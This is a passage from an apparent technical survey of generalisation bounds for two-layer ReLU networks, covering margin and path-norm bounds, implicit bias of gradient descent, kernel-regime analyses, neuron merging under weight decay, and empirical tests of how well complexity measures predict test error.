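So the network is a vote among thresholds on m fixed features, with θ = γ/(a·Σ_j |v_j|). There are infinitely many thresholds, but their VC dimension is only of order ln m. For infinite sets, Larsen and Schalburg cite a bound by Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), which replaces ln N with the VC dimension and has slightly larger logarithms. Larsen and Schalburg leave open whether this bound can be tightened as in the finite case.

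Which of these bounds is smaller depends on how many neurons contribute substantially to the output. Suppose m = 10,000 and every hidden output is close to 1, so A = 100. If one neuron has outgoing weight 1 and the rest have 0, then ‖v‖A is 100 and a·Σ_j |v_j| is 1. The voting bound is then far smaller, despite its factor of order ln m. If every outgoing weight is 0.01, both quantities are 100, and the halfspace bound is smaller.

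Neither bound remains valid when the hidden layer is trained on the same data. Suppose each input is one of a vast number of perpendicular unit vectors, and the labels are coin flips. A neuron whose incoming weights are the sum of all the positive training inputs outputs 1 on those inputs and 0 on the negative ones. The output layer, with a bias, then separates the training data with a margin of about 0.32 relative to the length of its inputs. For n = 10,000, the halfspace bound with C = 1 would be about 0.008 plus a small term in δ, but the test error is 1/2. The bound does not include the length of the neuron's incoming weight vector, which is about √(n/2).

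For the voting bound, the set of base classifiers now has to contain all threshold units, whose VC dimension is d + 1. Since |f(x)| is at most κR, the network is a vote with θ = γ/(κR). With no margin errors, Høgsgaard and Larsen's bound is of order (κR/γ)²·d/n up to logarithms. The rate is still 1/n, but the bound has a factor of d that the path-norm bound avoids.

### Smooth losses

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Smoothness, Low Noise and Fast Rates*, obtained a fast rate without that factor. They consider non-negative losses whose slope changes at a rate of at most H. Where such a loss has value ℓ, its slope is at most √(2Hℓ), because a steeper loss would eventually fall below zero. If the average loss is small, the slope is therefore small on most examples, and contraction contributes a smaller factor to the bound.

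The ramp loss has corners, but replacing its straight middle piece with half a cosine wave gives a smooth loss with H = π²/(2γ²) ≈ 4.9/γ². It still lies between the plain error and the margin error. For the path-norm class, their theorem then gives, up to constants and terms in δ,

test error ≤ L + √L·(κR/γ)·ln^1.5(n)/√n + (κR/γ)²·ln³(n)/n,

where L is the average smoothed loss on the sample. This holds when all the weights are trained.

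Because of the logarithms, for κR/γ = 7 and L = 0 the last term is smaller than 4κR/(γ√n) only above about 130 million examples, even without its constants. The faster rate is also lost if the network's norms grow too quickly with n. If κR/γ grows like n^(1/4), the last term falls like 1/√n up to logarithms, but if κR/γ grows like √n, the term does not fall at all.

### When one over the square root is the best possible

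The lower bound for halfspaces also applies to trained two-layer networks, because a pair of ReLU neurons with path norm κ can compute any linear function whose weight vector has length κ/2. If the margin error may be a constant such as 10%, then for some distributions in high enough dimension there is a network with path norm κ whose test error exceeds its margin error by order κR/(γ√n), so no proof can improve that rate for the whole class. If the margin error is zero, the same argument gives a lower bound of order (κR/γ)²/n times a logarithm, which the smooth-loss bound matches up to further logarithms.

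A lower bound on the gap for some function in a class may not apply to a good learning algorithm, which might avoid that function. In *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, Kontorovich and Larsen (2026) study halfspaces without a margin. They show that with a bias in d ≥ 2 dimensions, there are distributions for which some halfspace that fits all n examples has a test error of order d·ln(n/d)/n. The best algorithms guarantee order d/n, so the uniform convergence rate is worse by only a logarithmic factor. For lines through the origin in the plane, this factor disappears, and every line that fits the data has a test error of at most ln(2/δ)/n.

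Noisy labels slow the rate for every algorithm. If a label is +1 with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, it takes about 1/ε² examples to tell which. More generally, for a class of VC dimension D whose best member has test error τ, Kontorovich and Larsen cite lower bounds showing that no algorithm can guarantee an excess error below order √(τD/n). For D = 10, n = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, that is about 0.01, compared with D/n = 0.001 when τ = 0. Li and colleagues' lower bound for sparsely activated networks also relies on labels that are nearly fair coin flips.

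Fitting label noise also forces the ratio κR/γ to grow with n. Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped at random, in both the training data and new data. No classifier can then have a test error below 10%. If a network nevertheless fits every training label with margin γ, its margin error is 0, so for large n the path-norm bound can hold only if 4κR/(γ√n) is close to 10% or larger. κR/γ must therefore be at least about √n/40, or 24 for a million examples, and the bound stops falling as n grows. The ratio can also grow without label noise, as it did for Nagarajan and Kolter's networks on clean data.

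## Does training produce large margins, small norms and few active neurons?

The bounds shrink like 1/√n only if κR/γ stays bounded as the sample grows, and their proofs don't guarantee this. The ratio depends on which network training produces, and the many networks that fit the same data can have ratios that differ by orders of magnitude.

### Margins after the data are fitted

The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))) is never zero. Without weight decay, a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow without limit. The useful quantity is then the normalised margin γ/κ, where γ is the smallest margin on the training set.

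Lyu and Li (2020), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the ratio

(smallest margin) / (‖v‖² + ‖W‖_F²)

never decreases. The reason is that the loss weights each example by roughly e^(−margin). An example with margin 3 pulls on the weights about 150 times as hard as one with margin 8, so training keeps working on the worst examples.

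The denominator is ‖v‖² + ‖W‖_F² rather than κ, but in the limit the ratio is half the normalised margin. Gradient flow changes v_j² and ‖w_j‖² at the same rate, so their difference stays constant for each neuron. The gap between ‖v‖² + ‖W‖_F² and 2κ is Σ_j (|v_j| − ‖w_j‖)², which therefore stays bounded while the weights grow.

The process is slow. In a two-layer network, the squared norm of all the weights grows like ln t with training time t, so doubling it requires squaring the time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Nagarajan and Kolter measured growing norms in networks trained only to a margin of 10, so a theorem about the limit has little bearing on them. Lyu and Li's result for gradient descent with ordinary steps also requires a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU.

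### Stopping short of the largest margin

Lyu and Li showed that the direction of the weights ends up at a KKT point of the problem "minimise ‖v‖² + ‖W‖_F² subject to every margin being at least 1". A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but it need not be optimal here because the problem is not convex. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that for ReLU networks the limit need not be even a local optimum.

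A two-neuron example shows why. The inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. The first neuron starts in the direction (0, 1) with a positive outgoing weight. The second starts in the direction (0, −1), so it outputs zero on both inputs, receives no gradient and never changes. By symmetry, the first neuron keeps its direction. Its output on each input is a quarter of its size |v₁|‖w₁‖, so γ/κ = 0.25 throughout training.

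Two neurons that each point at one of the inputs would reach γ/κ = 0.515, the largest possible value. The limit is not a local optimum either. If we give the second neuron a tiny size ε, point it at the first input, and tilt the first neuron slightly towards the second input, both margins rise. We can then shrink the first neuron by about 2ε without either margin falling below its old value.

A wide network is less likely to get stuck like this, because each randomly initialised neuron has a 42% chance of being active only on the first input and the same chance of being active only on the second. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied the limit of infinitely many neurons that initially cover every direction. They proved that if the direction of training converges, it converges to the network with the largest normalised margin.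 The theorem assumes that the direction converges, and it gives neither a training time nor a sufficient width.

They also showed that if the labels depend only on a few directions in the input space, and the classes are well separated along them, the largest normalised margin has a lower bound that does not depend on the input dimension d. The incoming weights can lie entirely within these directions, so adding irrelevant coordinates need not change γ or κ, though it can increase R. Training only the output layer instead maximises the margin for a fixed kernel, which cannot ignore irrelevant coordinates in this way.

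### Weak weight decay, and a comparison with a fixed kernel

Weight decay leads more directly to the same network. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that as the penalty strength λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimiser of the penalised logistic loss approaches the largest possible value.

In the two-input example, a network with a smaller normalised margin needs larger weights to reach the same loss, so its penalty is larger. At balance, the penalty is λκ, and a network with normalised margin g has a logistic loss of about e^(−gκ). For λ = 0.0001, the sum of the loss and the penalty is smallest at κ ≈ 17 when g = 0.515, where it is 0.0018, and at κ ≈ 31 when g = 0.25, where it is 0.0035.

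Wei and colleagues then compared this network with the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. In their test case, the first two coordinates of each input are (±1, 0) for label +1 and (0, ±1) for label −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs, and dividing everything by √(d − 1) gives every input length 1. Four neurons can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, with κ = 4 and a margin of 1/√(d − 1) on every input. So κR/γ is at most 4√(d − 1) for the best network, however large the sample, and the path-norm bound needs on the order of d examples. They proved that any classifier built on the kernel needs on the order of d² examples.

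That comparison is between the best network and the best kernel classifier. The results on whether training finds the best network are less favourable. Wei and colleagues showed that a noisy version of gradient descent reaches the global minimum in a polynomial number of steps for infinitely wide two-layer networks. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) studied finite-width networks for regression with weight decay in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*. They split the space of weights into regions in which no neuron changes state on any training input. Nearly all regions contain a global minimum and no worse local minimum once the width is of order min(n^d, 2^n), up to a logarithmic factor. Without weight decay, a width of about n/d is enough to make worse local minima rare.

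The enormous width is necessary for some data. Suppose the training inputs are mutually orthogonal, with 50 positive and 50 negative labels. Each neuron then keeps its initial on/off pattern throughout training, and the best solution needs two particular patterns. Boursier and colleagues proved that, for weak enough weight decay, gradient flow from a random start reaches a global minimum with probability at most m/2^50, where m is the number of neurons. For a million neurons, that is below one in a billion.

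It is unclear how much this increases the path norm. With unit inputs and labels ±1, the smallest path norm that fits these 100 examples is 14.1, while a network that uses one neuron for each example has a path norm of 100. Boursier and colleagues suspect that trained networks have path norms only slightly above the minimum, but they leave this as an open question.

### Small norms when the weights hardly move

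The best understood regime is the one in which the kernel is a good description. If no neuron switches on or off, the output changes by

Σ_j v_j (w_j − w_j⁰)·x, summed over the neurons active on x,

which is linear in the change of the weights. Training is then a linear problem with fixed features, and proofs can follow gradient descent step by step.

Ji and Telgarsky fixed the outgoing weights at ±1/√m, drew the entries of the incoming weights from a standard Gaussian, and trained only the hidden layer, using the logistic loss and inputs of length 1. Their central assumption is a kernel margin γ_K. This means that, in the limit of infinite width, some way of moving every neuron by at most 1/√m changes the linearised output by at least γ_K in the correct direction on almost every input from the distribution. Since about half the neurons are active on any input, γ_K cannot exceed ½.

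Their test-error bound is

2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / (γ_K²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − 4δ, where ε is the target for the training loss. It applies to the step with the lowest training loss among the first T, with T of order 1/(γ_K²ε) up to logarithms.

The proof shows why the norms stay small. Let S be the sum, over all steps, of the step size times the average slope of the loss.

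1. No neuron can move further than S/√m, because the gradient for one neuron is at most 1/√m times the average slope.
2. Every step also makes progress along the separating direction, by at least about γ_K/2 times its contribution to S.
3. The weight matrix as a whole never gets further from its start than about 2Λ, where Λ = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ_K.

Together, the last two facts give S ≤ 4Λ/γ_K. With outgoing weights of ±1/√m, the path norm from initialisation κ₀ is at most m · (1/√m) · (S/√m) = S. The middle term of the bound equals this limit divided by √n.

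In this regime the path norm from initialisation stays bounded as n grows, apart from logarithms, provided that γ_K does. The ordinary path norm is not useful here because it is about √(md) before training starts. The contribution of the starting features, which an earlier section showed can grow with the width, disappears because the outgoing weights are fixed.

The required width, 4096Λ²/γ_K⁶, depends on n only through a logarithm, so increasing n from 10⁶ to 10¹² raises it by about a third. But even with the largest possible kernel margin, ½, the theorem requires 2.5 billion neurons for n = 10⁶ and δ = ε = 0.01, and the middle term of the bound is 0.79. For γ_K = 0.1 it requires about 10¹⁵ neurons, and the middle term doesn't fall below ½ until n reaches about two billion.

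### What the kernel margin measures

Unlike a parameter count, the kernel margin γ_K can be used to distinguish real labels from random ones. If a linear classifier through the origin separates the classes with margin γ₀, then γ_K is at least γ₀/2. For the two-coordinate problem above, Ji and Telgarsky proved γ_K ≥ 1/(60d). With random labels, however, γ_K is at most 1/√(20n) with 90% probability. Then 1/γ_K² is at least 20n, so the bound is, correctly, vacuous at every sample size.

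Any finite sample without parallel inputs has some positive margin, but the margin may shrink like a power of n, which makes the "polylogarithmic" width polynomial in n. A narrow network may also be unable to separate the data when linearised. In the two-coordinate problem with d ≥ 20 and at most √(d − 2)/4 neurons, the linearised network has probability ½ of failing to separate even four examples that differ only in the first two coordinates. Gradient descent may still succeed there by moving the weights further, but this kind of proof does not cover that case.

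### From 1/√n to 1/n

Ji and Telgarsky already obtained a faster rate for training that uses a fresh example at each step. Order 1/(γ_K²ε) examples, up to logarithms, are enough for a test error of ε averaged over the steps. For gradient descent that reuses its sample, combining their complexity estimate with a bound for smooth losses gives order 1/(γ_K⁴ε) examples, with large constants.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, removed the extra factor of 1/γ_K² by sorting neuron–input pairs into two groups. In the first group, w_j⁰·x_i is so close to zero that the neuron might switch between active and inactive during training. These pairs are few, so a crude estimate is enough. In the second group, the neuron doesn't switch, so its output changes exactly linearly with its weights.

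For the linear group, the signed sum that defines Rademacher complexity is the inner product of W − W⁰ with a random matrix that does not depend on W. Row j of that matrix is v_j Σ_i σ_i x_i, where the sum runs over the inputs on which neuron j is active. The matrix's squared Frobenius norm has expectation at most n, because the v_j² add up to 1. The complexity is therefore at most Δ/√n, where Δ bounds the Frobenius norm of W − W⁰.

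That distance is of order 1/γ_K up to logarithmic factors, whereas the limit on κ₀ is of order 1/γ_K². For γ_K = 0.1, that is 10 instead of 100. The fast-rate bound squares the complexity, so it becomes 100/n instead of 10,000/n. The crude estimate for the first group is negligible once the width is of order 1/γ_K⁸, which Ji and Telgarsky also require.

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024) had earlier proved the rate 1/(γ_K²n) using algorithmic stability, but only for smooth activations and on average over samples. Lei and colleagues' bound holds with high probability for the ReLU. It applies to the logistic loss on new data, averaged over all training steps, when the number of steps times the step size equals n. The test error is at most this loss divided by ln 2.

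Li, Lei and colleagues extended the result to deep networks in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (NeurIPS 2025). Their bound has a factor of L⁶ for L hidden layers, where earlier bounds had a factor exponential in L. In a small experiment, they trained two-layer networks of 128 neurons on the two-coordinate problem and found a test error of about 0.15·d²/n, which matches the predicted d²/n scaling. However, one series fixed d at 6, where the whole distribution has only 64 points, and 128 neurons is far fewer than the theorem requires.

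| Result | Network | Order of the bound | Width, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU | 1/(γ_K²√n) | 1/γ_K⁸ |
| Lei and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | 1/(γ_K²n) | 1/γ_K⁸ |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | ReLU, L hidden layers | L⁶/(γ_K²n) | L¹⁶d/γ_K⁸ |

All three assume inputs of length 1, fixed outgoing weights and a kernel margin on every training example, which in practice rules out noisy labels. Their guarantees are also for the fixed kernel. On the two-coordinate problem they give d²/n, and Wei and colleagues' lower bound shows that no analysis confined to the kernel could improve on this. Reducing the d² to order d requires neurons to turn towards the two useful coordinates.

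### How many neurons a minimum-norm solution needs

At least one of the networks that fit n training examples exactly with the smallest path norm has at most n retained neurons. We can write each neuron as a coefficient c_j times a ReLU with a unit weight vector, so that κ = Σ_j |c_j|. Each unit neuron has a vector of n outputs on the training inputs. If there are more than n neurons, these vectors are linearly dependent, so we can shift the coefficients along some direction without changing any training output. κ changes linearly along that direction until a coefficient changes sign. Since κ is already as small as possible, it must stay constant, so we can keep shifting until one coefficient reaches zero and drop that neuron. We can repeat this until at most n neurons remain.

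The argument shows only that a sparse solution exists. Other solutions with the same κ can have any number of neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak instead penalised the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute values of the coordinates of v_j w_j, biases included, with p strictly between 0 and 1. This penalty is strictly concave along the shift, so a minimum can't lie partway along it. Every minimiser therefore has at most n retained neurons, in any input dimension. With one input coordinate and a free straight-line term, the limit is n − 2.

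They also proved that, for p below a threshold that depends on the data, every minimiser has the fewest nonzero incoming weights and biases among its retained neurons. Finding that threshold may take exponential time. In their experiments on synthetic data, networks trained with p = 0.4 became sparser than networks trained with weight decay, and did so earlier.

With n neurons, there are still far too many for the parameter-count generalisation bound to be useful. That bound is of order √(sd/n) for s neurons, so s = n gives √d, which is vacuous. The bound is informative only if s is well below n/d, which depends on the data being simple.

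With one input coordinate, some network always has both the fewest neurons and the smallest norm. With more coordinates, the network with the smallest norm may not have the fewest neurons. Boursier and colleagues give examples of this in every dimension from 3 up. The labels come from a single linear function, and one neuron can fit them. From a small enough start and with weak enough weight decay, gradient flow converges with high probability to a network equivalent to one neuron, even though a network whose neurons point in two directions has a smaller norm. This holds however much width is added.

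### How weight decay merges neurons

When training starts from large weights, neurons can merge long after the network has fitted the data. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 200 neurons on a regression problem with one input coordinate and four training points. The data loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the neurons' directions were still widely scattered. Their sizes |v_j|‖w_j‖ settled around epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000 the surviving neurons had gathered into two tight groups, and the test error had fallen, well after the training error.

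Weight decay shrinks a weight vector but cannot turn it, so its effect on directions has to be indirect. It prevents an exact fit, which leaves a small error on each training point. For a given direction, let q be the average, over the training points, of that error times the output of a unit neuron in that direction. Once the two layers are balanced, the size A of a neuron with a positive outgoing weight changes at the rate

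dA/dt = −2A(λ + 2q).

The neuron grows where q is below −λ/2, shrinks where q is above it, and can keep a constant size only where q = −λ/2. Meanwhile its direction moves towards the nearest minimum of q. A neuron that is inactive on every training point gets no gradient from the data, so its size decays like e^(−2λt). Weight decay thus removes neurons that have no effect on the network's outputs on the training data but could still change its predictions on new inputs.

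The pull strengthens with time. As the weights shrink, the same error produces a weaker correction, so the remaining errors and q both grow, roughly like e^(2λt) early in this phase. Xu and colleagues prove that neurons near a minimum of q draw together exponentially fast. The rate is proportional to the depth of the minimum, which settles at λ/2, so the rate is at most about λ, and halving the weight decay doubles the merging time.

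That theorem assumes that, at all later times, the minimum stays deep, moves slowly and keeps away from the points where neurons switch. The paper supports these assumptions with experiments but does not derive them from the conditions at the start of training. It proves that q has at most 4n minima and maxima, so the number of groups could in principle exceed n. In further experiments, the network kept more directions than the target function has.

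Boursier and colleagues saw a similar delay with five input coordinates and 100 neurons. With a large initialisation, the network fitted the data after about 1,000 epochs, but its hidden weights did not concentrate on fewer directions until about 10 million. With a small initialisation, they concentrated within the first 1,000. Training usually stops soon after a network fits the data, so the network may never reach the merged state.

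Merging neurons reduces the parameter count but doesn't lower κ, because when neurons have the same direction and sign, the merged neuron's size is the sum of theirs. If the directions in each group lie within an angle φ of each other, replacing each group with one neuron changes the output by at most κφR. The argument for deleting small neurons then also applies here, so the test error of the original network is at most its margin error at 2κφR plus the parameter-count terms for the merged network. For κ = 10, φ = 0.01 and R = 1, the margin 2κφR is 0.2.

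### Sparse activity from large initial biases

Training does not have to make activity sparse if it is sparse at the start. Yang and colleagues proved that large initial biases keep very wide networks sparse throughout training, because each neuron's weights and bias move very little in the kernel regime. On an input of length 1, a neuron with Gaussian starting weights and bias b is active if its weighted input, a standard normal variable, exceeds b. For b = 1.86 this happens 3.1% of the time. If training moves each weight vector and each bias by at most 0.05, a neuron that becomes active must have started with a weighted input above b − 0.1, so the active share stays below about 3.9%, apart from random variation in the starting weights. With b = √(½ ln m), an average of at most m^(3/4) of the m neurons are active on an input at the start.

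In a network much wider than the input dimension, this holds for all inputs of length up to 1 at once, with an error of order √(d/m) up to logarithmic factors. It therefore meets the condition that Li, Sha and colleagues place on every allowed input.

Sparsity reduces the margins. If every neuron moves equally far and a share p is active on each input, the movement changes the output by at most pκ₀R. The ratio of κ₀R to the margin gained is then at least 1/p, which is 32 for p = 3.1% and 2 when half the neurons are active. Sparsity lowers the complexity only by a factor of about √p, so the bound gets worse overall. Fixed classes of sparse networks have the same trade-off.

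### Flat solutions under the logistic loss

Step size also affects which solution training finds. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the largest curvature of the training loss is below about 2/η, so large steps lead to flat solutions. For the squared loss and one-dimensional inputs, earlier work proved that flat solutions cannot overfit noisy data.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, showed that this fails for the logistic loss. Place n points evenly between −1 and 1 and give them any labels at all. There is a network with output +M on the positive points and −M on the negative ones, at which the largest curvature is at most of order

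(n²M + 1)·e^(−M).

The logistic loss flattens exponentially as correct predictions become more confident, so it looks flat even around a network that has fitted pure noise with enough confidence. For n = 100, the expression is about 4.5 at M = 10 and 0.0004 at M = 20.

The path norm does become large when the network fits noise. If the labels alternate, the slope of the function has to change by 2M(n − 1) at each of the n − 2 interior points. For n = 100, κ is therefore more than 19,000 times the margin, and the path-norm bound is vacuous, as it should be.

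Qiao and Wang also have positive results for one input coordinate. One bounds the generalisation gap by the size of the learned coefficients, so networks with small coefficients cannot overfit. Another uses flatness to get a nearly optimal rate, but only between the leftmost and rightmost points where the network's prediction is uncertain, and only if the excess loss on new data is already known to shrink. Neither result shows that gradient descent reaches such a network.

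## How is a bound computed, and does it predict test error?

Computing a path-norm bound for a trained two-layer network requires only the weights and the margins on the training examples, plus the starting weights if the bound measures distance from them. Experiments are needed to determine whether the bound tracks test error from one network to another.

### The calculation

Suppose every input has length 1. The path-norm bound that Lei and Xie state for a margin of 1 holds for every network at once. It therefore also applies to a copy of the trained network with every outgoing weight divided by γ, which has path norm κ/γ and a margin of 1 wherever the original has a margin of γ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every γ > 0,

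test error ≤ L_γ + 4(κ/γ + 1)/√n + 3 √( ln(2(κ/γ + 1)(κ/γ + 2)/δ) / (2n) ),

where L_γ is the average ramp loss at γ on the training data. The calculation has four steps.

1. Before training, choose δ, a way of scaling the inputs to length 1, and a grid of margins such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Save the starting weights.
2. After training, compute the path norm κ.
3. For each margin in the grid, compute L_γ and add the other two terms.
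4. Keep the smallest total.

This formula already accounts for the choice of path norm. It also accounts for the choice of margin, because it depends on κ and γ only through κ/γ, so margins can be added to the grid after seeing the data. If a bound is proved for one fixed margin, the grid must be chosen before seeing the data, and the confidence term must grow to cover every margin in it.

For Lei and Xie's handwritten digits, n = 13,007. At 95% confidence and γ = 1, a path norm of 10 adds 0.386 + 0.054 = 0.44 to the ramp loss. The bound becomes vacuous at a path norm of about 25.8, and a path norm of 30 adds 1.15. With a path norm of 10, doubling the margin to 2 lowers the added amount from 0.44 to 0.26, slightly more than half, because the rounding and the confidence term barely shrink. The larger margin therefore tightens the bound if the average ramp loss rises by less than 0.18.

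The next table applies the full procedure to a network with κ = 30. The ramp losses are invented.

| γ | Ramp loss L_γ | Other two terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

At γ = 1 the bound says nothing, but at γ = 4 it limits the test error of the same network to 45%.

### The version from initialisation

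Lei and Xie's other bound needs four numbers from the weights and the starting features: κ₀, ‖v‖, the Frobenius distance Δ = ‖W − W⁰‖_F, and A₊, the root mean square length of the hidden layer's output before training. For one output and inputs of length 1, the terms added to the ramp loss at margin 1 are

2(‖v‖ + 1)A₊/√n + 2(κ₀ + 1)(2 + √5 + c_m)/√n

and a confidence term that now pays for a union over three norms. At width 262,144, c_m is about 11.6. Dividing the outgoing weights by γ works here as well, since ‖v‖ and κ₀ shrink in proportion and Δ stays the same.

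With n = 13,007, ‖v‖ = 1.4, A₊ = 1, Δ = 2 and κ₀ = 1, the three terms are 0.04, 0.56 and 0.06, or 0.66 in total. The bound becomes vacuous once κ₀ passes about 2.2, whereas the ordinary path norm may go up to 25.8. But with the usual Kaiming initialisation, the ordinary path norm exceeds 25.8 before training in networks of more than about 260 neurons.

### Ways to get it wrong

Choosing the margin γ after training is valid only if the proof covers all margins at once. In the example with κ/γ = 10, using the γ that gives the lowest bound in a theorem for one fixed γ gives 0.39 instead of 0.44, but the stated 95% confidence no longer applies.

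Leaving out constants causes a larger error. Many papers summarise the bound as κ/√n, which is 0.09 for κ = 10, a fifth of the bound's true value. Comparing two bounds up to constants can show how they scale, but not whether either is below 1.

Comparing two networks at the same raw margin is also misleading. If A has κ = 10 and B is the same network with its outgoing weights tripled, the bound at γ = 1 adds 0.44 for A and 1.15 for B. A fair comparison uses each network's smallest total, or the same percentile of each network's training margins. Studies use different percentiles, and the choice affects the bound. If γ is the 10th percentile, about 10% of training examples have a smaller margin, so the margin error contributes 0.10.

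Preprocessing can also break the assumptions. Subtracting the average training image does so because that average depends on the whole sample, whereas dividing each image by its own length is safe because it uses no other example. One remedy is to treat the subtraction as part of the network and compute the norms for the raw inputs. Since w·(x − a) = w·x − w·a, the subtraction gives each neuron a bias of −w·a.

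### Measured values for two-layer networks

Lei and Xie computed their bounds for networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST) and airplanes from automobiles (CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images). The widths ran from 64 neurons to 262,144 on MNIST and 131,072 on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds each. They compared the results with the exact bounds from seven earlier papers and with the ordinary path-norm bound. Only the bound based on the path norm from initialisation stayed below 1 in every setting.

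A bound based on parameter count is vacuous even at width 64, where the network has about 65,600 weights, five times the number of digits. The 2018 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is vacuous above about 290 neurons, because its extra √(m/n) term alone exceeds 1. Lei and Xie left out the smoothness constant when computing Magen and Shamir's bound, which favoured that bound in the comparison.

Three features of the experiment limit what "below 1" means.

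The values bound the generalisation gap, so the training ramp loss must be added to bound the test error. Lei and Xie stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The ramp loss is at least as large as the training error, so it could add 0.1 or more to the bound for a network that stops near the threshold. Stopping early also keeps κ₀ small, and longer training would probably raise it.

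The bound also depends on the scale of the initial weights. If the incoming weights have variance 2/m, the first term is about 0.04 at every width. With the more common variance 2/d, it reaches about 0.68 at width 262,144, so the other terms must be small for the bound to stay below 1.

The paper reports no test errors, so it does not show how far the bound is from the true error. Because the formula contains κ₀ + 1, the bound cannot fall below about 0.12 for 13,007 images at 95% confidence, however little the network's weights move. If a network misclassifies 1% of new digits, the bound is at least about twelve times the true error.

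Neyshabur and colleagues computed bounds for harder, ten-class tasks. They used the CIFAR-10 networks from their study of weight movement and others trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They stopped training once the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs, set γ at the 5th percentile of the training margins, and included all constants and logarithms. They reported each bound as a capacity C. The gap scales like √(C/n), so a bound is informative only if C is below n.

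No bound met that condition. Only Neyshabur and colleagues' bound decreased over the whole range of widths, and above 1,024 neurons it was also smaller than the bound from the VC dimension. The other norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose steeply with width, while the test error kept falling.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks in each series differed only in width, and any quantity that shrinks with width, including 1/m, would have ordered them correctly. In a second test, which is harder to pass by accident, Neyshabur and colleagues also trained networks on random labels. The margins divided by the paper's capacity measure differed between true and random labels in the same way as the test errors.

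### Small bounds and correct rankings

A bound can be small and still rank networks incorrectly. Suppose two networks have test errors of 0.01 and 0.05, and a valid bound gives 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Choosing the network with the smaller bound would then select the one with the higher test error. Conversely, a measure that always equals a thousand times the test error ranks networks perfectly but is vacuous as a bound when the error exceeds 0.001.

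Held-out data are better than anything in this section for certifying a single network. Setting aside 2,000 of the 13,007 digits gives, by Hoeffding's inequality, a bound of the observed error on those digits plus 0.027. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) make this point in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* and add that such an estimate does not explain why the network does well. Norms and margins have to be justified by their ability to explain, so they should predict how the error changes when training changes.

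### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of that kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser), and stopped each one at the same training loss. They computed 40 measures for each network, then compared the ranking of the networks by each measure with their ranking by generalisation gap.

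They scored agreement with Kendall's coefficient, which is the number of pairs of networks in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. For three networks with gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and measured complexities of 3, 2 and 9, two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 1/3. Perfect agreement gives 1, a reversed ranking gives −1, and an unrelated measure averages 0.

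A single coefficient computed over all pairs of networks can mislead. If deeper networks have larger generalisation gaps, a measure that depends only on depth still scores well. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed the coefficient among networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. In their data, a measure that captures depth perfectly and is otherwise random scores 0.362 on the coefficient over all pairs but only 0.11 on the averaged one.

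Many norm-based measures were negatively correlated with the generalisation gap, so larger values tended to go with smaller gaps. The correlation was very strongly negative for the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is central to a well-known margin bound for deep networks. The best measures tracked how sharply the loss rises when the weights are disturbed, which is the idea behind PAC-Bayes bounds.

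Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a theory that predicts the right direction of change in 99 situations and the wrong one in the hundredth has a low average error despite having a counterexample. They trained thousands of networks on the same two datasets and scored 24 measures by their worst case, over more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For every measure, there was some change of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction.

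Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. None reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were right in a large share of cases. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. So norms can still be informative despite the negative correlations Jiang and colleagues found, but how informative they are depends on what varies.

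A bound can be correct and still fail a worst-case test, because its proof guarantees only an upper limit on test error, not that the bound ranks networks in order of test error. Both studies also used deep convolutional networks. Neither tested how the path norm from initialisation would rank two-layer networks across several settings at once, and Lei and Xie's bound is more recent than both.

### Changing the optimiser

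Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested the path norm directly. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 100 to 50,000 images of clothing (FashionMNIST), changing one training setting at a time. They then compared the test error with the path norm, both on its own and divided by the margin.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the sample grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
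| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, with no steady direction |
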